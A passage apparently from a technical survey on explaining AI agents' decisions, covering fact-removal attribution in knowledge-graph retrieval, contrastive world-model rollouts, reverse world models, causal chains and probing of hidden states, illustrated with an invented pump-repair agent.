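*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about medicine, so it doesn't need to measure how similar two answers are. The system finds the shortest path in the graph between the entities in a question, removes a node, an edge or a whole triple from the path, and checks whether the LLM picks a different option. Because a path has fewer parts than a page of text has words, the system needed only about 20 LLM calls per question on one set of questions, compared with 65 for RAG-Ex. Balanos and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were correct, and their check misses any fact that makes an option more likely without changing which one the LLM picks.

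### Redundant facts

Removing one fact at a time fails when two facts can replace each other. In the invented pump example, suppose the agent has found the 80 °C limit in both the manual and a service bulletin. Removing either entry leaves the agent with the other, so its decision can stay the same even if it relied on the limit.

| Sources of the heat limit in the graph | Predicted chance of failure | Action |
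|---|---|---|
| Manual and bulletin | 0.30 | Repair |
| Bulletin only | 0.30 | Repair |
| Manual only | 0.30 | Repair |
| Neither | 0.05 | Wait |

Removing the manual's triple alone doesn't change the decision, and neither does removing the bulletin's alone. Both would get an importance of 0, although the agent repairs the pump only because it has at least one of them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of LLM agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent has little effect because its clone can do the same work.

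A standard remedy from game theory is the Shapley value, which is the average change a fact makes to the result when the facts are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here, whichever triple comes first raises the chance of failure by 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.125. This divides the credit sensibly but requires many more runs. With 20 facts, there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets, so researchers usually estimate the value from a sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such values to choose what an LLM should read, found that single removals were less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

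If a database query looked up the limit, testing the pump agent may take less computation. The how-provenance formula for that lookup, a·b + a·c, already shows that the triples from the manual (b) and the bulletin (c) can replace each other, so an engineer knows to remove them together. Merging duplicates before the test also helps. XGRAG's F1 score on the story of Goldilocks was 0.71 with merging and 0.41 without it, although this result covers only one story and has the scoring weakness described above. The merged fact should still keep both sources.

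Testing a fact on its own can also reveal redundancy. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measures how much accuracy an LLM loses without the highest-ranked passages and how much it keeps with only those passages. The manual's triple would score 0 on the first measure, and 100 per cent on the second because it raises the chance of failure to 0.30 on its own. Together, these scores mean that something else in the context can have the same effect.

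The LLM's own memory can also hold a duplicate of the fact, which an engineer can't delete from the graph. Trinh and colleagues compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after an LLM had extra training on related material. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the before and after rankings for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.36 to 0.43. A low attribution score can therefore mean that a fact is irrelevant or that the LLM already knows it. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages one at a time was only slightly better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

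Running the pump agent once more without any facts about the seal would help separate these cases. If the prediction falls to 0.05, the graph supplied the information, even if no single triple was necessary. If it stays at 0.30, the LLM probably had enough information without those facts.

### Graphs with holes

Removing a fact can also make it look more important than it is, because the remaining input may be unlike anything in the agent's training. Balanos and colleagues give an example that seems to show this, although they don't discuss it in these terms. The LLM had to classify the condition of a baby whose missing kidneys had led to too little amniotic fluid and, as a result, underdeveloped lungs. One triple in the retrieved path named low amniotic fluid as a risk factor for a type of high blood pressure in the lungs. With the full path, the LLM chose "an association". When the system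 deleted only the words for the relation and left a gap between the two conditions, the LLM switched to "a sequence". But when the system deleted the entire triple, including those words, the LLM went back to "an association".

If the information in the relation had been decisive, deleting the whole triple should have changed the answer too. The gap itself may have disturbed the LLM. The damaged path also produced the better answer, since "a sequence" is the correct medical term. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which removing a structurally essential part of the prompt, such as the question, disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. The removed part then gets credit for its role in the prompt's structure.

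Deleting the node "seal" would leave the pump with an unnamed part and a heat limit attached to nothing. If the predicted chance of failure then jumped to 0.50, this might only show how the world model reacts to malformed input. Replacing the limit with another plausible value, such as 120 °C, is a safer test because it keeps the graph's form. If the predicted chance of failure then drops to 0.05, the number in the triple evidently affected the prediction.

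The result can depend on the replacement value. Replacing 80 °C with 82 °C might change nothing, because the pump runs at 85 °C and would still be too hot. An LLM may reject an implausible value such as 8,000 °C. Abbas and colleagues saw this effect when they changed the dates in their passages by different amounts. For one LLM with about 7 billion parameters, 4.6 per cent of claims came from memory when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of their largest model's records, the output included both dates and an objection to the source. An engineer should therefore try several believable values and report which ones changed the decision. If the bulletin also gives the limit, both triples have to change, or the graph will contain two conflicting limits.

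### Exact attribution inside a graph encoder

Some systems can measure part of a fact's contribution without removing anything. They pass the retrieved graph through a graph encoder, a neural network that compresses it into vectors, and give these vectors to the LLM together with the question. An ordinary encoder repeatedly mixes each node with its neighbours, so nobody can say exactly how much of the result came from one node. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, use an encoder that processes each node separately and then adds up the results. The contribution of node j is

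contribution(j) = f(xⱼ) × Σᵢ w(i, j)

Here xⱼ is a vector describing node j, f is a learned function, and w(i, j) is a weight based on the distance between nodes i and j. The encoder already computes these terms, so the contributions are exact and require no extra runs. Kor Sade and colleagues tested the system on a set of biomedical questions with two ways of retrieving the graph. When the search went only one step from its starting nodes, the system's first answer was right 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent for the best ordinary encoder. When the search went up to three steps, the gap was larger: 29.3 per cent for the system and 34.1 per cent for the best ordinary encoder.

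For a question about medicines that act on the protein MAPK1, three of about 200 nodes made up roughly 60 per cent of the total contribution. Showing a user only these three could omit facts that the answer depends on. When Kor Sade and colleagues gave the LLM only the 25 highest-scoring nodes for each question, the share of correct first answers fell by 9.8 per cent with the one-step search and by 27.6 per cent with the three-step search. They attribute the loss to missing bridge nodes, which contribute little themselves but connect nodes that contribute more. In the pump's graph, (pump, has part, seal) is a similar bridge, because without it the agent can't tell that the heat limit applies to its pump.

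This explanation is plausible but not well established, because the experiment removed everything outside the top 25, not just the bridges, and the detailed analysis covers a single question. More importantly for explaining a decision, the LLM in this system also reads the retrieved graph as text. The exact contributions describe only what went through the encoder, not the text or how the LLM used the two together.

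Attention scores, which HEX-RL uses to pick out triples, show how strongly a network weights each part of its input. They have a similar limit. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), an LLM was given the triples it needed to answer questions about films but still answered some incorrectly. The share of its attention on the triples along the direct path to the answer differed only slightly between right and wrong answers.

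### How often answers come from the graph

An engineer may also want to know how much an agent relies on its graph in general. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes the Knowledge Grounded Rate to measure this. An answer scores 1 if it came entirely from a query to the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the LLM chose among them from memory, and 0 if the LLM answered without the graph. The rate is the average score over all questions.

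| Method, with GPT-4.1-mini on the WebQSP questions | F1 of the answers | Knowledge Grounded Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without a graph | 47.7 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph, an earlier graph-searching agent | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 78.0 | 90.4 |

The result for the LLM without a graph is a useful warning that a system can answer many questions correctly while its graph contributes nothing. However, the rate depends on the route that produced an answer and involves no intervention. It is a fair measure for answers that came directly from a query, since the query could return only what the graph contained. The value of 0.5 is a convention and doesn't mean that the graph supplied half of the answer. The rate also doesn't identify which fact mattered in a given case.

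Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by the average F1 to get a combined score for faithfulness and accuracy. If half the answers come from the graph and half are right, this score is the same whether the right answers came from the graph or from memory, so it can hide the fact that every answer from the graph was wrong.

### When the output is an action

Measuring influence is easier when the agent produces an action with a score. "Repair the pump now" and "Do not repair the pump now" are almost identical as texts, but they are opposite decisions. For an agent that plans at decision time, an engineer can compare the scores directly. The useful quantity is the margin between the two actions:

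margin = score(repair) − score(wait)

The margin is −4 − (−6) = 2 with the heat-limit triple and −4 − (−1) = −3 without it, so the triple adds 5 to the margin and changes the action from waiting to ordering the repair. Suppose another triple, which records the pump's age, raises the chance of failure only from 0.27 to 0.30. Without it, waiting would score −5.4 and the margin would be 1.4, so the age adds 0.6 to the margin, but the agent would order the repair anyway. We would miss this contribution if we checked only whether the action changed, and we could mistake the age for a reason for the repair if we checked only whether the scores changed.

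The margin also filters out facts that affect both options equally. A triple that lowered the scores for repairing and waiting by 2 units each wouldn't change the margin or the choice, so it wouldn't help explain why the agent repaired the pump rather than waiting. The margin depends on the utility model as well as the facts, so the same triple can change it by different amounts under different utility models.

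If a trained policy chooses the action, there may be no such scores, but the policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and these can be compared instead. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a test for models that choose from a list of options. The test removes one piece of the document at a time and measures how the probabilities of the options change. With m pieces, this takes m + 1 runs, including one with the full document. For agents that act over many steps, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) similarly measures how much less likely a given behaviour becomes when one earlier step is missing.

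Some differences between runs have nothing to do with the missing fact, as *ConMem* (2026) points out for LLMs with and without access to a memory. If the pump agent's predicted chance of failure varies by 0.03 between identical runs, a change of 0.02 after removing a fact is not evidence that the fact mattered. *DriftGuard* (2026) reduces this problem with paired replays. Both runs start from the same saved state, with the same tools, surroundings and random seed, and differ only in whether one memory is neutralised. *DriftGuard* uses three such pairs, takes the majority result, and compares only the first action the agent takes in each run. This restriction is sensible because a repair changes the pump's condition, so the agent's later decisions will differ for reasons that have little to do with the triple.

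An engineer must also decide where to remove the fact. If the manual's triple is deleted from the stored graph, the search may find the bulletin's triple instead, and the agent may still order the repair. Deleting it from the facts already retrieved prevents this substitution. A developer who plans to remove a false triple permanently should test by deleting it from the stored graph, since this shows how the agent will behave afterwards. Deleting it from the retrieved facts is better for explaining the February repair, because it leaves the agent's other inputs from that day unchanged.

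Influence is also different from usefulness. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) values a set of memories by how good the agent's answers are when it has them. If the LLM misreads a heat limit of 180 °C as 80 °C and this causes a needless repair, the stored limit has a negative value by that standard. In a perturbation test, it has the same influence as a correct limit of 80 °C.

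## Explaining an action by its predicted consequences

A technician who knows that the heat limit changed the decision may still ask what would have gone wrong if the agent had waited. The triple mattered because it raised the predicted chance of failure. To explain that prediction, an engineer runs the agent's world model forward twice, once for the repair and once for waiting, and shows the technician where the two predictions diverge.

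### Comparing two futures

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, described an early version of this forward method:

1. The user asks about an alternative, for example why the agent didn't go right until it reached a wall and then up.
2. The system turns the question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's learned values for the actions that the user named. The new values are Q(s, a) + B(s, a), where Q is the expected future reward for action a in state s, and B is the bonus. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the current state.
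3. A transition model, which does the job of a world model, simulates both policies for the same number of steps.
4. Classifiers translate the simulated states into everyday terms, such as "next to the monster". The explanation reports the consequences that follow from one policy but not from the other.

In the invented pump example, suppose the next inspection is three weeks away and the world model predicts one week at a time.

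| | Repair now | Wait | Chance that the waiting pump has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | New seal, no leak | Worn seal, no leak | 0.04 |
| Week 2 | New seal, no leak | Slow leak likely | 0.13 |
| Week 3 | New seal, no leak | Leak likely | 0.30 |
| Score | −4 | −6 | |

The predicted futures start to differ in week 2, when the old seal probably begins to leak. The technician can dispute this prediction, for instance by pointing out that seals of this make have never leaked so soon.

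A single rollout would have been misleading. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step, which yields one readable future. But each week the pump is more likely to hold than to fail, so the most probable future after waiting has no breakdown and a cost of 0, which makes a repair that costs 4 look like a mistake. The agent orders the repair because waiting could also lead to a less likely future that costs 20, so an explanation has to show that future and give its probability.

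Sampling several rollouts helps only if there are enough of them. If the chance of failure is 0.30, a batch of ten rollouts has about a 15 per cent chance of containing at most one failure, which would make waiting seem cheaper than repairing. Both options should also face the same random events, as the two runs do in *DriftGuard*'s paired replays. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) shows that sharing random events removes the 2 × Var(C) that separate events would add to the variance of the difference between two actions' outcomes, where C is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the action.

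The engineer must also define the alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which forces a simulated car to take a different action once, lets its usual policy drive for seven more steps and shows both paths on the same road. If the pump agent could reconsider every day, this method would make it wait today and order the repair tomorrow, so the two futures would look almost the same. A technician who meant "wait until the inspection" needs a rollout of that whole plan, which the method of van der Waa and colleagues can approximate.

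COViz gets its alternative paths from a simulator, which shows what would happen. A rollout of the agent's own world model shows what the agent predicted, which can be different. If the true heat limit is 180 °C, an accurate simulator would show the pump running without trouble until the inspection, and the repair would seem inexplicable. The agent's rollouts would explain the repair because they include the false 30 per cent. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) makes a similar distinction between simulating an agent forward and recovering the outcomes it learned to expect in training. One of its examples compares the two for a blackjack player trained on a small, fixed set of games.

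Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing both futures. In two user studies, Amitai and colleagues asked people to work out what different driving agents preferred. People did better with COViz plus a breakdown of expected reward by type than with either alone, probably because a picture of two futures doesn't show how much each outcome counts for the agent. Leaving out what the futures share doesn't always help, though. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared explanations of whole policies and found that complete ones generally worked better than contrastive ones of the same size or larger. For a future as short as the pump's, showing both columns in full seems sensible.

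A person also has to be able to read the rollout. Wenninghoff (2024), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, built a prototype that decodes DreamerV3's rollouts into pictures of the predicted future. The pictures are blurry and measure 64 by 64 pixels, although the latent states behind them may hold details that the decoder loses. A worse problem is that the imagined world doesn't persist, so an agent that imagines walking in a circle may not return to the same place. World models that predict text don't need to decode their predictions into pictures. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an LLM to predict its surroundings in sentences, such as a list of the objects on a side table. The training rewards any prediction whose meaning is close enough to the real outcome, so an otherwise correct sentence with a wrong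 temperature might still be rewarded.

### Generating the state the agent needed

Sometimes the technician already knows what waiting leads to and wants to know what would have had to be different for the agent to wait. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh and colleagues try to answer this with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them.

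The reverse model trains alongside DreamerV3's ordinary world model, on a modified copy of the same recorded experience. The system removes the rewards and the signals that show whether an episode continues, reverses each sequence, and shifts the actions by one step so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. The reverse model learns from these pairs to predict a compressed version of the earlier image, which a decoder turns into a picture. Each model has 25 million parameters.

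To produce an explanation, the system gives the reverse model the action the user would have preferred and the state that action would have led to. The model generates an earlier state from these, and the user sees it next to the real one. For the pump, a useful result would be a state with the seal at 75 °C, which would suggest to the technician that the agent chose to repair because the seal was too hot.

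Singh and colleagues tested the method with 70 people and a virtual robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the experimenters had changed the kitchen, and the robot failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see.

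| Change to the kitchen | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The pictures clearly helped, and people who saw them took no longer and reported less mental effort. In the hardest scenario, 27 of the 37 people with an explanation still gave a wrong answer, but only 1 person in 33 was right without one.

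The experiment also suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training each in a kitchen that never changed, because they needed agents that would fail in a simple environment. The reverse model learned from the same unchanging kitchen, so its pictures would tend to show the kitchen as it was before the tampering. A participant could then find the change by comparing two pictures, without learning anything about how the agent chooses. A control group that saw plain images of the original kitchen would have tested this, but the control group got no second picture. If the agent had been trained in varied kitchens, participants would have no single "normal" layout for comparison, and the pictures might help less.

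### Whether the agent would choose the preferred action there

According to the explanation, the agent would have done what the user wanted if it had been in the generated state. Singh and colleagues report no test of this claim, and reversing the dynamics doesn't guarantee that it is true. Suppose the technician preferred waiting. From today's state, with the pump at 85 °C, waiting leads to a pump that is still running at 85 °C next week. Given that outcome, a perfect reverse model could correctly return today's state, in which the agent ordered the repair instead of waiting.

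The method can still work, because the training data come from the agent's own behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the reverse model learns to favour earlier states s in proportion to

P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) × d(s)

The first term is the chance that action a leads from s to the next state s′. The second is the chance that the policy chooses a in s, and the third is how often s occurs in the data. If the pump agent had always waited below 80 °C and always repaired above it, the second term would rule out today's state and make the reverse model favour a cooler pump. This is a reason to expect many generated states to be right, but the recorded experience also includes exploratory actions and actions from earlier, worse versions of the policy. The third term, d(s), favours common states, which is probably why an overfitted agent produces pictures of its familiar kitchen.

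An engineer can check the claim by giving the generated state to the agent and seeing what it does. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did this in *GANterfactual-RL* for agents that play Atari games. Their method trains an image generator to alter a game screen just enough that the agent should pick a different action, for example by removing a ghost from Pac-Man's path, and doesn't reverse time. The agents picked the intended action in 46 to 70 per cent of the altered screens, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for an earlier method. A reverse world model might do better or worse, but these results are a good reason not to assume it will succeed.

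User studies can't replace the check. Huber and colleagues also asked people to identify the priorities of three Pac-Man agents, with one point for each agent. People averaged 0.8 points without explanations, 1.18 with the older method's screens and 1.65 with the newer method's. Yet at most 28 per cent of the older method's screens had the intended effect on the agent. People can evidently learn something from pictures that are mostly wrong about the agent's choices, so the better scores in the coffee study don't show that its pictures were right.

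Applying this check to DreamerV3 would require a plausible history along with the image, because the policy also depends on an encoding of what came before. Huber and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem because their agents take the last four frames as input, and they repeated the generated frame four times.

Another approach, used in *STACHE* (2025), looks for the state closest to the real one in which the policy picks a different action. For the pump, an engineer could lower the temperature one degree at a time, run the agent at each step and report the first temperature at which it waits. This is easy with a few readable variables and much harder with images. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid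 worlds and Atari games. The nearest state may also be one that nobody can bring about, such as one in which the pump is ten years younger. Singh and colleagues hope that users will change the surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but their study didn't test this.

### Causal chains from action to reward

Comparing two predicted futures shows how they differ, but not how the action causes the difference. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) build a world model that records which variables affect which others, and use it to trace a path from an action to a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier causal explanations relied on a handmade graph.

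The method starts from a list of named variables and uses a statistical test to determine whether each current variable or action affects each variable at the next step. It draws an edge between the two if they remain related once the values of all the other current variables are known. A small neural network predicts each next-step variable from its causes alone and gives each cause a weight that depends on the action. To explain a decision, the method simulates the most likely future for several steps, keeps the edges with large enough weights and highlights every path that ends in a reward.

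In a version of the strategy game StarCraft II where the agent earns a point for each marine, such a chain explains why the agent builds supply depots, which produce nothing themselves. The agent needs depots to build barracks, which produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. For the pump, a chain might run from waiting to an overheated seal, then to wear, a breakdown, and the consequences for production, parts and safety.

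Yu and colleagues measured how well the method recovers true causes in a small environment that they had filled with misleading correlations. It identified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0 per cent for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent for using the attention weights without a causal test. The causal test matters because in StarCraft the attention weights alone produced chains that wrongly showed the number of depots growing naturally with time. Agents trained with the causal model performed nearly as well as those trained with ordinary world models.

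A correct chain can still fail to explain a decision. The path from waiting to a breakdown exists whether the chance of failure is 0.30 or 0.05, but the agent repairs in the first case and waits in the second. Explaining the choice requires the numbers from the rollouts as well as the chain. The chain also describes the environment more than the agent. Yu and colleagues argue that training an agent with the same model makes the explanation more faithful. This is reasonable, but the trained policy acts without using the model and may have learned a shortcut.

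A missing edge is ambiguous too. The StarCraft model contained no link from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that the player spends. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having explored too little. In a moon-landing game, they found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest and concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy, but too little data could explain the missing causes equally well.

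Later work has made causal graphs faster to learn and extended them to larger games. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that edges tied to single actions explain little when a player commands many units at once. For example, anyone watching the game can already see that attacking units damage the enemy's base. Its graphs instead connect strategic quantities, such as the numbers of barracks and of each type of soldier. They take half a second to learn in a small strategy game where standard methods take 7 to 21 seconds. In four test environments, the graphs predicted the agent's next action correctly in 86.0 to 91.4 per cent of cases. A plain decision tree did better in the simplest environment and worse in the other three. In a study with eight experienced players, all eight answers given with the causal graph were correct, compared with four of eight without it.

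These results concern predicting behaviour, which is easier than explaining it. Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs imitate what the policy does and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) has stronger evidence of cause and effect, because it randomly disturbs a policy's actions while the policy runs and measures the effect on total reward. The method found biases and typical failures in a robot that plays table tennis. However, it explains why a policy tends to succeed or fail, not why the policy chose a particular action.

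*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses large general-purpose models to link earlier events to later ones, mainly to improve training. These links do not depend on the reward, so they remain valid when the reward changes. This would also be useful for the pump, because heat wears out the seal whatever penalty the factory puts on a breakdown. An engineer who changed the penalty would only have to redo the last step of the chain.

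### When the world model is wrong

All these explanations depend on the accuracy of the world model, which falls as rollouts get longer because no real observations arrive to correct its errors. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 50-step rollout right only about 36 per cent of the time. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline on a scale where 100 per cent means that predicted and actual latent states agree perfectly. Models trained to predict one step ahead scored 37 to 51 per cent after one second and 0 per cent after 30 steps. Training on sequences of 10 to 40 steps, together with a different way of computing each step, raised the scores to 96–98 per cent after one second and 73–86 per cent after 30 steps. Long rollouts can therefore be useful, but an engineer should find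 out how far ahead a given model can be trusted and end the explanation there.

The problem is worse for questions about alternatives. "Why didn't you wait?" concerns an action that the agent tends to avoid in this situation, so its training data may contain few examples of what follows. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their reverse model is tied to what the agent routinely experienced, and that world models tend to forget dynamics that don't matter for the policy. The predicted future is therefore likely to be more accurate for the chosen action than for the alternative, and a comparison between the two may reflect this difference in accuracy.

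Good performance doesn't prove that an agent's world model is accurate. Schmidt and colleagues tested whether several models' predictions of the latent state one second ahead were closer to the true future state than to 512 others. They also recorded each agent's reward, out of a maximum of 1,000, on three simulated control tasks.

| Model | True future identified | Pendulum | Reaching arm | Pole on a cart |
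|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| world2vec, best version | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2, a successor to the TD-MPC planner, earned high rewards on all three tasks but identified the true future in only about one case in eight. This low accuracy may be partly because the test data came from random actions, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had learned from their own, more skilful behaviour. The test is therefore a somewhat unfair measure of their ordinary predictions, but it is relevant to explanation because a user may well ask about an action that a skilled agent would never take.

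A model can also predict most of the future well and still get the difference between two actions wrong. Chen, Wang and Li added 64 irrelevant, constantly changing variables to four control tasks. An ordinary world model then picked the best first action in only 25 to 30 per cent of cases, about as often as guessing would. A model of the same size that learned only the differences between actions reached almost 100 per cent on the easiest task and 96 per cent on the next, but 31 per cent on the hardest. The irrelevant variables made this an extreme test. Still, a contrastive explanation consists of differences between actions, so a low average prediction error is not enough to justify one.

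A better check is to compare the model's ranking of actions with the real system's ranking. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) does this for 64 short action sequences at a time. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.62. It fell to 0.34 when the experimenters shuffled which consequence belonged to which action, so the model had learned something about the effects of actions.

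An engineer might check the model's prediction that the pump has a 0.30 chance of failure after waiting by counting how many pumps failed when left running at that prediction. The agent's own records will contain almost no such cases, because it orders a repair whenever the predicted chance is above 0.20. The evidence would have to come from maintenance logs that predate the agent, from similar pumps elsewhere, or from occasionally letting a pump run where a breakdown would do little harm.

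## Reading what the world model represents inside

Even if 30 per cent of pumps fail after the world model predicts a 0.30 chance of failure, that match doesn't show what the model tracks. It may track the temperature of the seal, or it may have learned only that pumps fail more often in summer. Either kind of model could predict 0.30 today, but only one that tracks seal temperature would predict a lower chance after the technician cooled the seal.

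Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, demonstrated this problem. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then briefly trained it to output the force on each planet. The forces it gave implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of the data. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for continuing orbits.

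An engineer can also explain an agent's decision by looking inside the network. The model, including its mistakes, is the right thing to study for this purpose. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that such work interprets the model and not the world, which is a fair warning to scientists who hope to discover physics that way.

### How a probe works

A network's hidden states are the lists of numbers that it computes between input and output. A probe is a small model that learns to read a variable from them. To build one for the pump, an engineer would record the hidden state h at thousands of moments, note the seal temperature y at each, and fit

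ŷ = w·h + b

where ŷ is the probe's estimate, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The engineer then scores the probe on moments that it didn't see in training:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average temperature. A perfect probe scores 1, always answering with the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes on two world models that predict Atari games. IRIS compresses each picture into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next picture by gradually removing noise from a random one. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and Pong, a simple table tennis game, and got the true positions from the games' memory. These are the R² values for Breakout, from the best layer of each model:

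| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |

We learn almost nothing about the world models from the results for the paddle and the score, because a probe can read both from the picture itself. Another of Zhang's baselines, a random model, scored −1.14 on the paddle. It was easy to beat because it had evidently lost information that the picture contains.

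The ball's position is better evidence, because a linear probe can't recover it from the pixels. The models must have reorganised the picture in a way that makes the position easy to read. But the part of IRIS that compresses the picture already scored 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions added only 0.02. The ball's speed and direction would have been a stronger test, because a single frame doesn't show them. Zhang acknowledges that probing single frames may miss what the models represent about change over time.

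### Pushing the hidden state

A probe finds a correlation between the hidden state and a variable. To test whether IRIS uses the variable, Zhang changed the hidden state in one of its middle layers:

h′ = h + α·ŵ

The vector ŵ is the list of probe weights scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the push. Zhang then used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. This change had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the push for the paddle and both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concluded that the model uses these representations.

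The correlation probably does not support this. For small pushes, the KL divergence generally grows with the square of the push, whatever the direction. If α rises in even steps from zero, α and α² have a correlation of about 0.97, so most directions would usually give a high correlation. Pushing equally hard in random directions would test this, but Zhang reports no such control. The effect sizes are more informative. At the same α, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. But if random pushes also gave 0.002, the ball's result would not distinguish its direction from a random one.

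Zhang also didn't test whether the prediction changed in the right way, only whether it changed. For example, a push towards "ball further right" should produce a picture with the ball further right. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) applies a stricter test to models that solve cube puzzles. It uses probes to overwrite the model's representation of the current cube with that of another cube, and counts a success only if the model's next move suits the other cube.

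### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The missing control matters because it has overturned this kind of inference elsewhere. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its hidden states. By the last step, their probes could tell with about 90 per cent accuracy whether a Sudoku grid broke the rules, among other things. Yet removing the directions the probes had found from the hidden states had about the same effect as removing random directions. The hidden states clearly mattered, since blanking one of the two at every step cut the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3 per cent.

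This doesn't prove that the network didn't use the information. It may have held a second copy elsewhere, just as the pump agent's graph can hold the same heat limit from the manual and from a bulletin. But it does mean that a high probe score can't establish that the network uses what the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that probes could read the count from some parts of the network even though swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. Swapping other parts changed the answer although probes could read little from them, so a low probe score doesn't rule out use either.

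How a world model arranges information also matters for an agent that plans. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Probe scores differed by at most 0.03 between versions, while the success rate ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The planner in these tests prefers actions whose predicted latent state is close to the goal's. Even when the model contains all the right information, the planner can still choose badly if the model places a bad outcome nearer to the goal than a good one.

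A world model can also represent the present correctly but mispredict an action's effects. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this on a simulated running cheetah. In three versions of one video-prediction model, probes read the current task variable with an R² of 0.58 to 0.61. Vakalis then made the same changes to the cheetah's actions in the simulator and in the model, and compared their effects on its speed five steps later. The R² for the model's predicted effects was between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect. A second type of world model scored close to zero, so the severity varies. For the pump, finding today's seal temperature in the hidden state would not show that the model correctly predicts how waiting affects the seal.

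Part of DreamerV3's latent state is a random sample from a set of probabilities, and the rollout continues from that sample. Vakalis could reliably read the current task variable from the probabilities but not from the sample. An engineer who probed only the probabilities would overestimate the information available to the next step.

### Changes that must last

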